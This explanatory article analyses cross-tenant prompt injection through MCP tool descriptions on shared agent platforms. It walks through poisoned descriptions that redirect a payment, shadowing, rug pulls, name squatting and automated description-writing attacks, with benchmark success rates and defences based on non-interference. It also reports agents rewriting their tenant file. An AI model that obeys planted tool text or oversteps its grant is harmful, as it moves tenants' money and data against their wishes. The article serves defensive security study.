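# Cross-tenant prompt injection on shared agent platforms, and how to isolate third-party tools

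## How a shared agent platform works

On a shared agent platform, one company, the platform operator, runs AI agents for many customers. An agent is a program that wraps a language model. The model reads and produces text, and the program turns some of the model's output into actions, such as looking up a record or sending money. Each customer is a tenant, a term from cloud computing for a party whose data and agents should stay separate from those of every other customer on the same system.

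Many platforms also let outside parties, including tenants, supply tools for the agents. A tool is a function that an agent can call. Its publisher describes it in ordinary language to help the model choose when to use it, and the model processes that description along with the rest of its input. A tenant who publishes a tool can therefore put text in front of another tenant's agent. If that text changes what the agent does, it is a cross-tenant prompt injection.

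The example here uses two invented tenants, Alder and Birch. Alder publishes a tool that converts currencies. Birch is an accounting firm whose agent reads suppliers' invoices and can send payments. Birch needs Alder's tool only because some invoices are in euros.

### Agents, contexts and tools

A model's context is everything it reads before producing its next output: the instructions, tool descriptions, tool results, and conversation so far. The model keeps no memory between outputs, so the surrounding program has to supply the whole context every time.

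A model cannot run anything itself. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a short structured text with the tool's name and arguments. The program reads the call, sends it to the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model writes an ordinary answer instead of another call.

Before a tool can be used, somebody has to register it by adding its name, description and input format to the operator's catalogue. Other customers' models will read what Alder writes there, though to Alder registration looks like filling in a form.

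### The Model Context Protocol

A platform can define its own format for tool calls or use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024 as an open protocol that lets an agent application discover and call the tools a server offers. The project released the current version on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* reports that Anthropic counts more than 10,000 MCP connectors for Claude and that this figure has not been independently verified.

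Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the protocol's three roles. The host is the application that contains or calls the model; it enforces security policy, handles the user's consent and brings together the context. The host contains clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server provides tools, and sometimes data and ready-made prompts. On a laptop, the host is one person's application. On a shared platform, the operator's service is the host for every tenant, and Alder runs one of the servers.

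An exchange follows the order that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a definition of each tool: a name, a description and an input schema (a formal statement of the parameters it accepts), with optional extras such as annotations, which are labels about the tool's behaviour.
2. The host places these definitions in the model's context.
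3. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments.
4. The client sends the name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request.
5. The server returns a result, and the client passes it to the model.

The publisher's error text also enters the context, because clients should show the model any error that a tool reports so that it can correct its arguments and try again.

Hosts handle the second step differently. Some now use tool search, which loads a definition only when the model needs it. Anthropic claims this can cut the context tools use by more than 85% when an agent has several servers. With tool search, Birch's model reads Alder's description less often, but Alder still wrote the text it reads.

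### One request from Birch

A bookkeeper at Birch asks the agent to pay an invoice from a supplier in Lyon. The model first calls the invoice reader, which returns a bill for 1,200 euros. It then calls Alder's tool with the amount and the two currencies, and Alder's server returns 1,032 pounds. Next, the model calls the payment tool with that sum and the account number on the invoice. When the confirmation arrives, the model sends the bookkeeper a message that the bill is paid.

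Nothing has gone wrong here. But the context by now contains the work of several hands:

| Text in the context | Who wrote it | When it enters |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions for agents on the platform | Platform operator | At the start |
| Standing instructions, such as a payment limit | Birch | At the start |
| Definitions of the invoice reader and payment tool | Platform operator | At the start |
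| Definition of the conversion tool | Alder | At the start |
| The request to pay | Birch's bookkeeper | At the start |
| The model's own tool calls | The model | After each output |
| The invoice | The supplier, who is not a tenant | After the first call |
| The converted sum | Alder's server | After the second call |
| The payment confirmation | The payment service | After the third call |

Alder wrote two of these texts, the definition and the converted sum. The agent requested the sum, but the definition was in the model's context before the model did anything. On a platform without tool search, the definition would have been there even for an invoice in pounds. Both texts were in context when the model wrote the payment call, the only step that moves money.

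### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The form that matters most for tools is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it instead of talking to the agent. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with establishing this form. The text could be in an invoice's footer, Alder's description, or the reply from Alder's server.

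The difficulty arises because a model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software splits text. An operator can add markers to show where the user's request ends and a tool's result begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than a tool's output. But the markers are tokens too, and the weighting is only a tendency learned in training. A programmer can send a database the query and the user's data separately, so that the database never executes the data, but language models have no separate channel for data.

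Maloyan and Namiot gave agents several MCP servers, put one of them under an attacker's control, and measured how often the attacker could steer the agent's use of the others. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 61.3% of attempts. This attack success rate fell to 47.2% when they added a sentence to the agent's instructions forbidding it to pass data between servers unless the user confirmed. The test used the December 2024 version of the protocol and three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B), so neither figure is a fair estimate for a platform today. Newer models may resist much better. The test still illustrates the limited protection that a written instruction gives, since nearly half of attempts still succeeded with the instruction in place.

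A model can't ignore every instruction from a tool's publisher, because a useful tool description is partly made of instructions. For example, Alder has to be able to write that amounts must be whole numbers of cents, and Birch's model should follow that instruction. On 24 November 2026, Anthropic announced that MCP servers can also publish "skills", step-by-step guidance on using a service, which Claude loads when needed. Diario TI pointed out that the announcement gives no details of how anyone reviews these instructions. A platform has the difficult task of letting Alder's text govern the use of Alder's tool while preventing it from influencing the payment.

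### Why ordinary tenant separation is not enough

Companies have run software for many tenants on shared machines for decades, usually with a single database. In a conventional accounting service, when a Birch employee logs in, the server works out from the login that the request belongs to Birch, and fixed code limits every database query to Birch's records. A programmer wrote those queries in advance, so the text in an invoice can't change which records the code fetches.

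A common programming mistake here is to trust an identifier. If a request is for shopping cart 4417, the server must still check that the cart belongs to the requester. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that houses MCP, likewise warns that an identifier in a request is not evidence that the agent may use it, and that the server has to check ownership on every call.

The warning matters more with agents because the model now does part of the job that fixed code used to do. MCP describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which tool to call and fills in the arguments based on whatever is in the context. If a tool takes a customer number, text in the context can influence which customer's records the agent requests. The agent also has Birch's authority to pay, so an attacker who can get the agent to make a payment doesn't need to steal a password.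 Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

The July 2026 version of MCP makes the point more pressing. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that this version removed sessions, which let a server remember a connection from one request to the next. A server that needs to keep something between calls now returns a handle, a plain string that the model passes back as an argument in later calls. The designers state that a server with authenticated callers should treat a handle only as a name and check the caller's permission each time it receives one. If the server skips this check, the handle the model supplies determines which record the server uses, whether or not the caller has permission to access it.

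### Four things that tenants can share

People who say that two tenants "share an agent" may mean any of several arrangements, and the risks differ a great deal.

On nearly every platform, the tenants share a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Sharing them doesn't by itself carry text between customers, because the weights stay fixed while the model runs. The model's output depends on the weights and the context, so when Alder's agent finishes a job, nothing Alder wrote remains in the weights to affect Birch's agent. If the operator trains the model further on customers' conversations, the weights do change and could carry information between customers, but such training is a separate choice that the operator can decline.

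When tenants share a tool catalogue, the operator stores Alder's description once and copies it into the context of any tenant whose agent has the tool. In MCP, a server labels its tool list "public" if a cached copy may go to different users, or "private" if it belongs to one authorization context, meaning one set of access rights. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* describes private as the default in the official Python library. A public list is efficient and reasonable for a currency converter, but it also means that one edit by Alder can reach every tenant that uses the tool. If a server marks a list as public when its contents depend on the caller's permissions, a shared cache could give one tenant's list to another.

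Tenants may also share stored state or a service that keeps it, such as a document index, an agent's long-term memory, or a tool server that holds records for all tenants. One tenant can write text there that another tenant's agent retrieves into its context, perhaps weeks later.

Lastly, two tenants may share a context. An operator might summarise support tickets from twenty customers in a single run to save money, or put one agent in a chat channel where staff from Alder and Birch both post. The model then reads the tenants' private text together, with no catalogue or store in between, and only its judgement keeps Birch's figures out of an answer to Alder.

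### Isolation and trust in the MCP specification

A design principle of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the history, sends each server only the information it needs, and controls any interaction between servers. This benefits Birch because Alder's server receives an amount and two currencies, but not the invoice.

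The principle limits what a server can read, but not what its text can influence once the host has put it in the context. Gathering context from all the clients is one of the host's listed duties. Maloyan and Namiot objected that the 2024 specification defined no isolation boundaries between servers, and that the context mixed servers' outputs with no record of where each came from. The first objection is too strong for the current text, which does limit what a server can read. The second still applies, since neither the architecture rules nor the tool rules require a host to track which server wrote what. Maloyan and Namiot accept that letting tools work together is a deliberate choice with real benefits. Birch's payment depends on it because Alder's number has to reach the payment tool.

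The firmest rule on trust concerns annotations, the labels a publisher can give a tool, such as read-only or destructive. Under the Model Context Protocol tool rules, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, though the rules give no test for which servers deserve trust. Annotations can affect whether the user is asked for confirmation. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post from March suggests that a host might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server and ask the user before running a destructive one. A pre-release text of the specification's overview applies the same distrust to descriptions of tool behaviour generally. But a host that distrusts Alder's description must still show it to the model, or the model will not know how to use the tool. The host can take its distrust into account when choosing whether to ask Birch's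 bookkeeper for confirmation, but it cannot make the model read the description sceptically.

The remaining safeguards are mostly recommendations. A person should be able to refuse a tool call, and clients should show the arguments before sending them and validate results before the model reads them. Servers must sanitise their outputs, but this requirement offers little protection when the server belongs to the attacker. According to the overview, MCP itself "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so implementors should build the consent and access controls themselves. The protocol also has no "tenant" role. The closest equivalent is the authorization sent with a request, which a server may use to decide which tools to list. The platform operator therefore has to build any separation between Alder and Birch inside the host.

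## Who can attack whom, and what isolation should guarantee

A threat model lists who might attack a system, what each attacker can do, and what the defender assumes. The operator needs one before separating Alder from Birch, because a defence against a malicious invoice may do little against a malicious tool publisher.

### The parties and what each controls

Five kinds of party have a hand in Birch's payment:

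| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Platform operator | The company that runs the agents | The code that assembles contexts, the tool catalogue, the general instructions |
| Publisher | Alder | Its tool's definition, its server, and every result the server returns |
| Tenant administrator | Birch's IT manager | Which tools Birch's agent has, its standing instructions and payment limits |
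| User | Birch's bookkeeper | The requests, and the answer when the agent asks for confirmation |
| Outsider | The supplier in Lyon | Documents and messages that the agent reads |

One company can hold several of these roles. Alder is a publisher to Birch, but it is also a tenant with its own agents and users, so it has a valid login to the platform.

Alder's tool can do harm even if Alder is honest. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), which deals with attacks through tool descriptions, assumes an attacker who either runs a server or breaks into someone else's. The attacker picks a harmless, weakly regulated tool, such as a weather service, to reach a sensitive one. A currency converter would work just as well. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, adds people who slip rogue updates into tools and insiders who misuse legitimate access.

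### The attacker's powers

The weakest attacker can only publish a tool. The operator can read the tool's definition before any customer's agent does, which gives the operator one good chance to catch a problem. But it has to read the description as well as the code. *Think Twice Before You Act* describes an attack that changes only the tool's natural-language text and can work even if the agent never calls the tool.

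An attacker who can also edit the tool later bypasses that review. Gaire and colleagues describe publishers who change a tool's definition after installation to take data, which is often called a "rug pull".

Control over results is harder to police, since no reviewer sees a result in advance. Alder's server could answer a thousand requests honestly, then return a malicious answer when the amount is large. The harm that answer can do depends on its format. *PIPES* (2026) studies an outsider who controls one field of an otherwise honest response, such as the tags on a restaurant listing, and must keep to the field's data type. If the operator accepts only a number from the converter, Alder can still lie about the exchange rate, but it can't send text to Birch's model.

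The most far-reaching power an attacker can have is writing to shared state that other tenants' agents read, such as a memory or document index. Birch can avoid Alder's tool definition and results by not enabling the tool, but text that Alder writes to a shared store can reach tenants that never enabled it. Gaire and colleagues warn that malicious text can persist across sessions and agents through shared files or reused tool registries.

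Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, a study of agents on a hotel-management system, skip the ranking and assume a worst-case adversary. This adversary can put any text in the agent's context, which they treat as full control over which tools the agent calls and with what arguments. The adversary can also send forged requests straight to the tool server, hold a valid login with few rights, and read everything that comes back to the agent. Assuming full control is pessimistic about models, but a defence that withstands this adversary will work however many powers Alder really has.

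### What the operator assumes is safe

In their threat model, Baig and colleagues assume that the adversary can't obtain the database password, run code on the server, change the server's source code, or forge the signature of the identity provider, the service that checks logins and issues signed statements of what each user may access.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026), by contrast, trusts the user, the system prompt and the program around the model, but distrusts tools that connect to third-party services. It also assumes that the model may go wrong while processing a tool's output. The difference over users matters on a shared platform because other tenants have no reason to trust Birch's bookkeeper, even if Birch does. The operator should therefore follow Baig and colleagues on this point.

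The operator also has to make these assumptions true. In Baig and colleagues' test set-up, an ordinary file recorded which hotel an agent was working for, and some agents rewrote it. A signature doesn't help with honest mistakes either. If an administrator gives a user access to the wrong tenant, the system will enforce that access as granted.

### The confused deputy

None of these powers gives Alder permission to move Birch's money, so Alder has to use Birch's agent as a confused deputy.

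*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the pattern with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there, including the customers' billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

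Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and a user who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one on.

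Baig and colleagues argue that an agent built on a language model is a worse deputy than the compiler. They call a deputy "stochastic" when it meets three conditions:

- **Delegated authority:** it has authority over more than the current request needs, and it selects which part to use.
- **Non-deterministic selection:** its selection comes from a process with no guarantee of correctness, so the same inputs may lead to different choices.
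- **Channel confusion:** instructions and data reach it through a single channel, so anyone who can place text there competes with the people it works for.

Birch's agent meets all three. It can pay any account, although the bookkeeper asked about one invoice. The model produces the account number by sampling, with Alder's description and the bookkeeper's request in the same context.

Baig and colleagues say that the classical remedies fail under channel confusion because they depend on a deputy that can reliably tell instructions from data. This seems only half right. The compiler could safely hold two capabilities because its fixed code would always use the correct one for each job, whereas a model might mix them up. But an agent can't misuse a capability it never receives, and Baig and colleagues' own design relies on this by taking the choice of tenant away from the model.

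### Can the model's judgement be part of the argument?

Baig and colleagues conclude that a security argument can't assume the deputy will behave correctly. Their 373-trial experiment gives some support to the objection that models are getting better at refusing. GPT-5.4-mini obeyed a fake system directive in all 18 attempts, while three newer models from the GPT-5.6 generation obeyed it in none of 15 and Claude Opus 5 in none of 13. The comparison between the OpenAI models probably overstates the progress, since the older one was a small variant.

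The reply is not enough to defend the premise, though. The GPT-5.6 models went 30 trials without a failure across two kinds of injection, which is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 11%. More trials would narrow that range but could not guarantee zero failures. If an injection succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker whose description appears in a million contexts can expect about a hundred successes.

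The operator doesn't control the rate, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the fake directive in all 18 attempts, so an operator that switched model suppliers could lose its protection without changing its own code. Some harmful requests also contain nothing suspicious. A request to compare two hotels' figures is legitimate if the user has clearance for both and a breach if not, and the wording may be identical.

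So Baig and colleagues are right about the premise, but refusal is still worth having, partly because their boundary leaves a lot out. Their formal goal, which they call scope confinement, is that whatever the agent does, it gets back only records belonging to tenants that the user's login covers. Suppose Alder's description leads Birch's agent to pay the wrong account. Birch loses the money, but the system has still met the goal because the agent read only Birch's records.

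### Non-interference as the goal

Birch therefore needs a goal about influence as well as access. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a suitable one, non-interference, which means that one party's inputs don't affect what another party's system does.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it as a test. Take the full sequence of actions by everyone on the system, and call it α. Make a second sequence, purge(α), by deleting the actions of every party that should have no influence on Birch. Run both from the same starting state, then let Birch perform some action b. The system is secure for Birch if, for every α and b,

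output(run(α), b) = output(run(purge(α)), b)

In the example, the deleted actions include Alder registering its tool and editing the description. Militaries used this idea for secrecy, where classified input must not affect what an uncleared reader sees. Here it protects integrity, so Alder's input must not affect what Birch's agent does.

Rushby's test assumes a deterministic machine, which always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. But a language model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list. Two runs may differ even without an attacker, so comparing them proves little.

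Loosening the test to require only that the set of possible outcomes stays the same would make it too weak, as Volpano and Smith show in *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*. In their example, a program has a secret bit and a public bit, and two parts of the program take turns according to a coin flip. The public bit can end up as 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so the set of outcomes never changes. But it ends up as 1 with probability 1/2 when the secret is 0, and with probability 13/16 when the secret is 1. Someone who watches repeated runs with the same secret can soon make a good guess at it.

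The loose test would be nearly useless for language models, because almost any output has some tiny probability even without an attack. An attack that raised the chance of a wrong payment from one in a billion to one in two would pass it.

### Before Birch enables the tool

The probabilities themselves have to stay the same. Gray (1992) gave a definition for probabilistic systems that builds on Goguen and Meseguer's, and the goal for Birch can take a similar form. Let x be everything that bears on the agent's work and doesn't come from Alder, such as the bookkeeper's request, Birch's instructions and the invoice. Let a and a′ be any two sets of things that Alder might register, including nothing at all, and let y be a complete sequence of actions by Birch's agent. Then for all x, y, a and a′,

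P(y | x, a) = P(y | x, a′)

An operator can achieve this without trusting the model. If ordinary code keeps Alder's text out of Birch's context and every store Birch's agent reads, the model has the same input under a and a′, so its output has the same distribution. Engineers can look for violations by running the same request many times with and without Alder's registration.

The goal covers the agent's actions but not how long they take. It also excludes the catalogue page, where Alder's listing is supposed to influence Birch's administrator.

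### After Birch enables the tool

Once Birch has enabled the converter, the equality can't hold, and Birch wouldn't want it to, because a converter that doesn't affect the agent is useless. Isolation must instead keep Alder's influence within the calls and fields that Birch granted.

Rushby calls this kind of policy "channel control". His main example is an encryption device that receives readable messages on one side and sends them out on the other. The message body must pass through the cipher, while the header bypasses it so that the network can read the address. The receiving side may influence the sending side only through these two routes.

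Birch's grant might cover a call with an amount and two currencies, and one number in return. Let h be the record so far of the agent's actions and the sums that the converter returned. Let z be the agent's next action, given that it isn't another call to the converter. The goal is then

P(z | x, h, a) = P(z | x, h, a′)

If two versions of Alder's description have led to the same calls and the same sums, the agent must be equally likely to pay any given account under either version. This is much harder to achieve than the goal before enabling, because a model must now be able to read Alder's description.

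A platform that met this goal would still leave Birch with two problems. First, Alder could return a false sum through the permitted field, so Birch would want its own check on the exchange rate. Rushby treats how components on a permitted route must behave as a separate question. Second, an account number is also a number, so a description could get the agent to enter one as the amount and send Birch's data to Alder through a field Birch had approved. The grant therefore has to restrict what the number represents as well as its format.

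It's unclear how close a commercial platform could come to this. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence that acts on an agent's tool calls, uses probabilistic non-interference as a yardstick but doesn't claim to achieve it. According to the paper, this is difficult because one description can produce different behaviour in every context, and no review of the description can list all the contexts.

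*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) is more ambitious. It presents a formal agent language that tracks where data came from, with a machine-checked proof that every agent written in it satisfies a form of probabilistic non-interference. A variant of the theorem holds even when the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. On a set of simulated banking tasks, attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer might learn from whether a run finishes, and operators get it only if they run their agents on this system.

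### Three failures that people often merge

A cross-tenant prompt injection changes what Birch's agent does, and Alder needn't see any of Birch's data to carry it out.

Data can leak between tenants without an injection or an attacker. If a programmer forgets a filter or a cache returns the wrong entry, someone at Alder can see Birch's records. The known cases at Asana and in ChatGPT are of this kind. Baig and colleagues found the conditions for a similar leak in a hotel database. The hotels shared a guest registry, and in the worst link between two tables, 15.72% of rows connected one hotel's data to another's. A query that filtered the bookings by hotel but not the guest records would have disclosed names and telephone numbers. Teaching the model to spot injected instructions would not prevent such leaks.

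Tool shadowing can happen entirely inside one tenant. If Birch's staff write two private tools and the description of one changes how the agent uses the other, no text has crossed a tenant boundary, so even perfect separation between tenants wouldn't prevent it. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, one hostile server steered an agent's use of other servers, which shows that the mechanism works. Shadowing can also be part of a cross-tenant injection, as when Alder's description changes how Birch's agent uses the payment tool.

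Real cases of cross-tenant injection are harder to find. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes a category for failures of isolation between tenants, but the entry describes a leak, in which a host shares a context across users' sessions. The paper also cites two real-world incidents. In one, a malicious file in a public GitHub repository led a developer's assistant to send out data from private repositories. This was a prompt injection, but it came from an outsider's file, not another customer's tool. In the other, a conventional software flaw in the client package mcp-remote let a malicious server run commands on a user's machine.

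Neither incident shows a tool registered by one customer steering another customer's agent on a commercial platform. For now, the argument that this could happen rests on two facts: a shared catalogue can put one tenant's text into another tenant's context, and models sometimes follow such text. A real instance might be hard to recognise afterwards, since the logs would record Birch's agent using Birch's own login to make a payment from Birch's account.

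## How a registered tool steers another customer's agent

Suppose someone who controls Alder's converter wants to steal Birch's next euro payment. They add a passage to the tool's description that presents routing money through their own account as a normal step in settling foreign invoices. Five things then have to happen before Birch loses any money, and none of them requires a call to Alder's server.

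### From the catalogue to the payment

To get the operator to list the tool, the attacker needs an account that may publish and a description that passes review. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a paper on gathering threat reports about MCP, points out that harmful text can sit in the descriptions of individual parameters as well as the main description, or use zero-width characters that a human reviewer can't see. Rejecting the tool at review would protect every tenant, but automatic scanning catches only some of these texts. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions.

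The attacker then has to get the description to Birch. On some platforms an administrator enables each tool by hand, so the attacker needs a product Birch wants. On others, software searches the catalogue when an agent needs a tool, so the attacker needs text that ranks well for the request. An administrator can decline the tool in the first case, and an operator can limit the search to tools the tenant has enabled in the second.

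Next, the host copies the description into the context. If it copies the text unchanged, the attacker doesn't need to do anything at this step. Shaikh and Montaruli inspected eleven agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, and found no check on the content of tool descriptions in any of them. A host could instead substitute a description that the operator wrote, or keep the converter and the payment tool in separate contexts.

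The model now works out how to pay the invoice, with the bookkeeper's request and the attacker's passage in the same context. The attacker needs the model to treat the passage as part of the payment procedure. The main obstacle at this stage is the model's training, and most published experiments measure how well it resists such passages.

Finally, the model writes a call to the payment tool with the attacker's account number. The payment succeeds only if Birch's agent is allowed to pay unfamiliar accounts and nobody checks the number against the supplier's details. Ordinary code could make that check regardless of what the model had read. So could a bookkeeper who read the confirmation request carefully.

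### Instructions that work without a call

*Jumping the line*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in April 2025, demonstrated an attack that begins as soon as a client connects to a server. The test tool's description contained false claims about the user's operating system, including that every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix let anyone on the machine read and change the user's home directory. The description also listed questions for which the model should apply this rule without calling the tool. Claude Desktop and the other applications and models that Trail of Bits tested added the prefix when they used other servers' tools.

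MCP's main safeguards miss this attack. A host that asks for consent before each call never asks about the malicious tool, because the agent never calls it. Keeping servers apart doesn't help either when the model reads an instruction from one server and carries it out through another.

Invariant Labs, another security company, demonstrated a related attack in the same month. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) gives a simplified version. A tool that adds two numbers has a third parameter for free text, and its description contains an instruction to fill that parameter with the contents of a private file. The call to the adder contains the stolen file, so a host that inspected the arguments could catch the theft. A host could inspect every call to Trail of Bits' tool and still miss that attack, because the harm occurs in calls to other tools.

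Both demonstrations used a handful of examples. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the *MCPTox* benchmark from 45 real MCP servers with a total of 353 tools. They put a poisoned tool in the agent's system prompt beside the legitimate ones, gave the agent a harmless request, and recorded which tool call it wrote. An attack counted as a success only if the agent used a legitimate tool for the harmful action.

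The average attack success rate was 36.5% across 20 model settings. Secondary reports often give 72.8%, which is correct only for o1-mini, the model with the highest rate. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) repeat the 72.8% figure in the peer-reviewed version. The number of test cases is less certain, because the abstract gives 1,348 but the paper's three types of attack add up to 1,497. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are historical. Outright refusal was rare, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

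The benchmark's findings about how attacks are worded may hold for longer. According to Wang and colleagues, an effective description combines a condition for acting, the harmful action, and a reason that makes the action seem necessary. In Alder's case, the condition is a foreign invoice, the action is a change of account, and the reason is the supposed settlement procedure.

To test this, they took attack instructions that earlier researchers had written for tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. These instructions contained an action but no condition. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B followed 0.1% of them, compared with 41.8% of the purpose-built descriptions. Stock phrases added little to the average success rate. An order to disregard all previous instructions raised it by 2.6 percentage points, and a tag marking the text as important raised it by 2.0. On Claude 3.7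 Sonnet, the tag reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 47.7% to 6.4%. Because the attack barely needs such phrases, a reviewer checking Alder's description has more reason to suspect a passage that reads like dull documentation.

### Shadowing a trusted tool

Birch's loss would be a case of tool shadowing. The agent still makes the payment the bookkeeper asked for, but Alder's text has changed one argument.

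Wang and colleagues found that this kind of change worked best. Attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time on average when the poisoned description altered a parameter in a call that the user had requested, and 26.7% when it had to make the agent call a different tool during a related task. They suggest that a changed parameter is harder for an agent to notice because the call itself still matches the request. It is harder for a person to notice too, since Birch's bookkeeper expects a payment to the Lyon supplier and only the account number would look unfamiliar.

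An attacker can also automate the writing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, did this for attacks in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool but calls a more powerful one in its place. Their system works as follows:

1. One language model writes five versions of the description.
2. A second model receives m sample requests with each version in its context. A version earns 1 point whenever this model calls the target tool, half a point if it calls the poisoned tool, and nothing otherwise.
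3. A third model judges whether the version looks malicious. If so, the version loses m/2 points.
4. The best version and the reasons for its failures go back to the first model, for up to three rounds.

The attacker needs to know which tools the victim has, but not the victim's requests or the internals of the victim's model. On a shared platform, the attack is even easier to prepare because Alder is also a tenant and can test descriptions on its own agent, which may run on the same model and host as Birch's.

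Li and colleagues ran 548 of the MCPTox cases once on each of 12 model settings. The 84.2% that secondary reports give for this attack is the highest result, and it comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model. The improvement claimed for that model is also doubtful. Li and colleagues measured 48.2% for the original, hand-written descriptions, whereas Wang and colleagues measured between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same type of attack on the same model. The two groups' results are broadly similar for the other models they both tested, so something specific to GPT-3.5-turbo probably differed.

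Better evidence comes from o1-mini, where automation raised the rate from 59.5% to 82.9%, and DeepSeek-V3, where it raised the rate from 44.8% to 78.4%. Automation barely helped against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Qwen3-8B without reasoning followed only 7.4% of the automated attacks. The automated descriptions were also harder to detect. In the o1-mini setting, one scanner flagged 17.2% of the hand-written descriptions but only 1.0% of the automated ones. A stricter method caught 77.4% of the hand-written descriptions and still caught 31.4% of the automated ones.

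### Name collision and squatting

Writers on MCP security often use "shadowing" for a different problem, in which a malicious server intercepts calls meant for a trusted one. When Shen and colleagues compiled MCP-38, they noticed that earlier studies had used "name collision" and "shadowing attack" for overlapping ideas. The two problems need different defences. In shadowing as defined here, the call still goes to the genuine payment tool, so checking the tool's identity would reveal nothing wrong.

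A name collision occurs when two tools have the same name and the host has to choose which definition to use. If Alder could register a second tool under the name of the operator's payment tool, a poorly designed host might send Birch's payment details to Alder. The attacker only needs to be able to choose the tool's name. Adding the publisher's name to each tool's name, or rejecting duplicate names, would prevent this attack.

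Shaikh and Montaruli came across such a rule by accident. In 14 of their 45 scenarios, the malicious tool had the same name as a legitimate one. The framework Pydantic AI refuses duplicate names, so 250 of its runs ended before the model received any input. Attacks on it succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 23% to 26% for nine of the other configurations. The experiment doesn't show how often the other frameworks would choose the wrong tool on their own, because in five of them the researchers' own code merged the two tool lists and kept the malicious definition.

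Rejecting duplicate names doesn't prevent tool squatting, where a tool's name is misleading but not identical to another's. Alder could call its tool something like "secure payment" and wait for an agent or an administrator to pick it over the genuine one. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where MCP defences belong, describes a squatted tool that intercepts the agent's first request and then supplies instructions that affect everything the agent does afterwards. Shen and colleagues class squatting as a failure of identity, which calls for signatures and authentication. They cite community reports from Smithery and Glama, two registries of MCP servers, as evidence that people have already tried manipulating descriptions and squatting on names.

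Better models may not help much here. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the attack depended on how the tool's description was worded, the newer models called the malicious tool less often than the older ones, or about as often. When the attack depended only on the tool being present, the newer models called it in 94% of trials under one condition and 100% under another, while the older models called it in 100% under both. Training a model to distrust strange instructions does little to protect it when the only lie is about who made the tool.

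### Descriptions written to win selection

Every publisher wants agents to choose its tool, and an honest description of a good tool should help. A description becomes an attack when it gets the tool chosen because of how the search works rather than because the tool suits the task.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, studied the two stages by which an agent finds a tool in a large catalogue. First, a program called a retriever turns the request q and each tool's text d into lists of numbers, f(q) and g(d), which it arranges so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It scores each tool by

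similarity(f(q), g(d))

and passes the k highest-scoring tools to the model. The model then reads those k descriptions and picks one.

Shi and colleagues designed their attack, ToolHijacker, for an attacker who can't see the tool catalogue, the retriever, the model or the victim's exact requests. The attacker builds stand-ins for all of them and writes a tool description in two parts. The retrieval part summarises a function that would answer five sample requests, which brings its embedding close to those of real requests. The attacker repeatedly rewrites the selection part until the stand-in model reliably picks the tool. Shi and colleagues also tried a version that adjusts the wording token by token, using the stand-in models' internal calculations.

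The attack works far better with both parts. In a test on one task, the tool reached the top five every time with the retrieval part alone, but GPT-4o chose it in only 5% of cases. With the selection part alone, the tool reached the top five in 65% of cases, and GPT-4o chose it in 63%. With both parts, it reached the top five every time, and GPT-4o chose it in 99% of cases.

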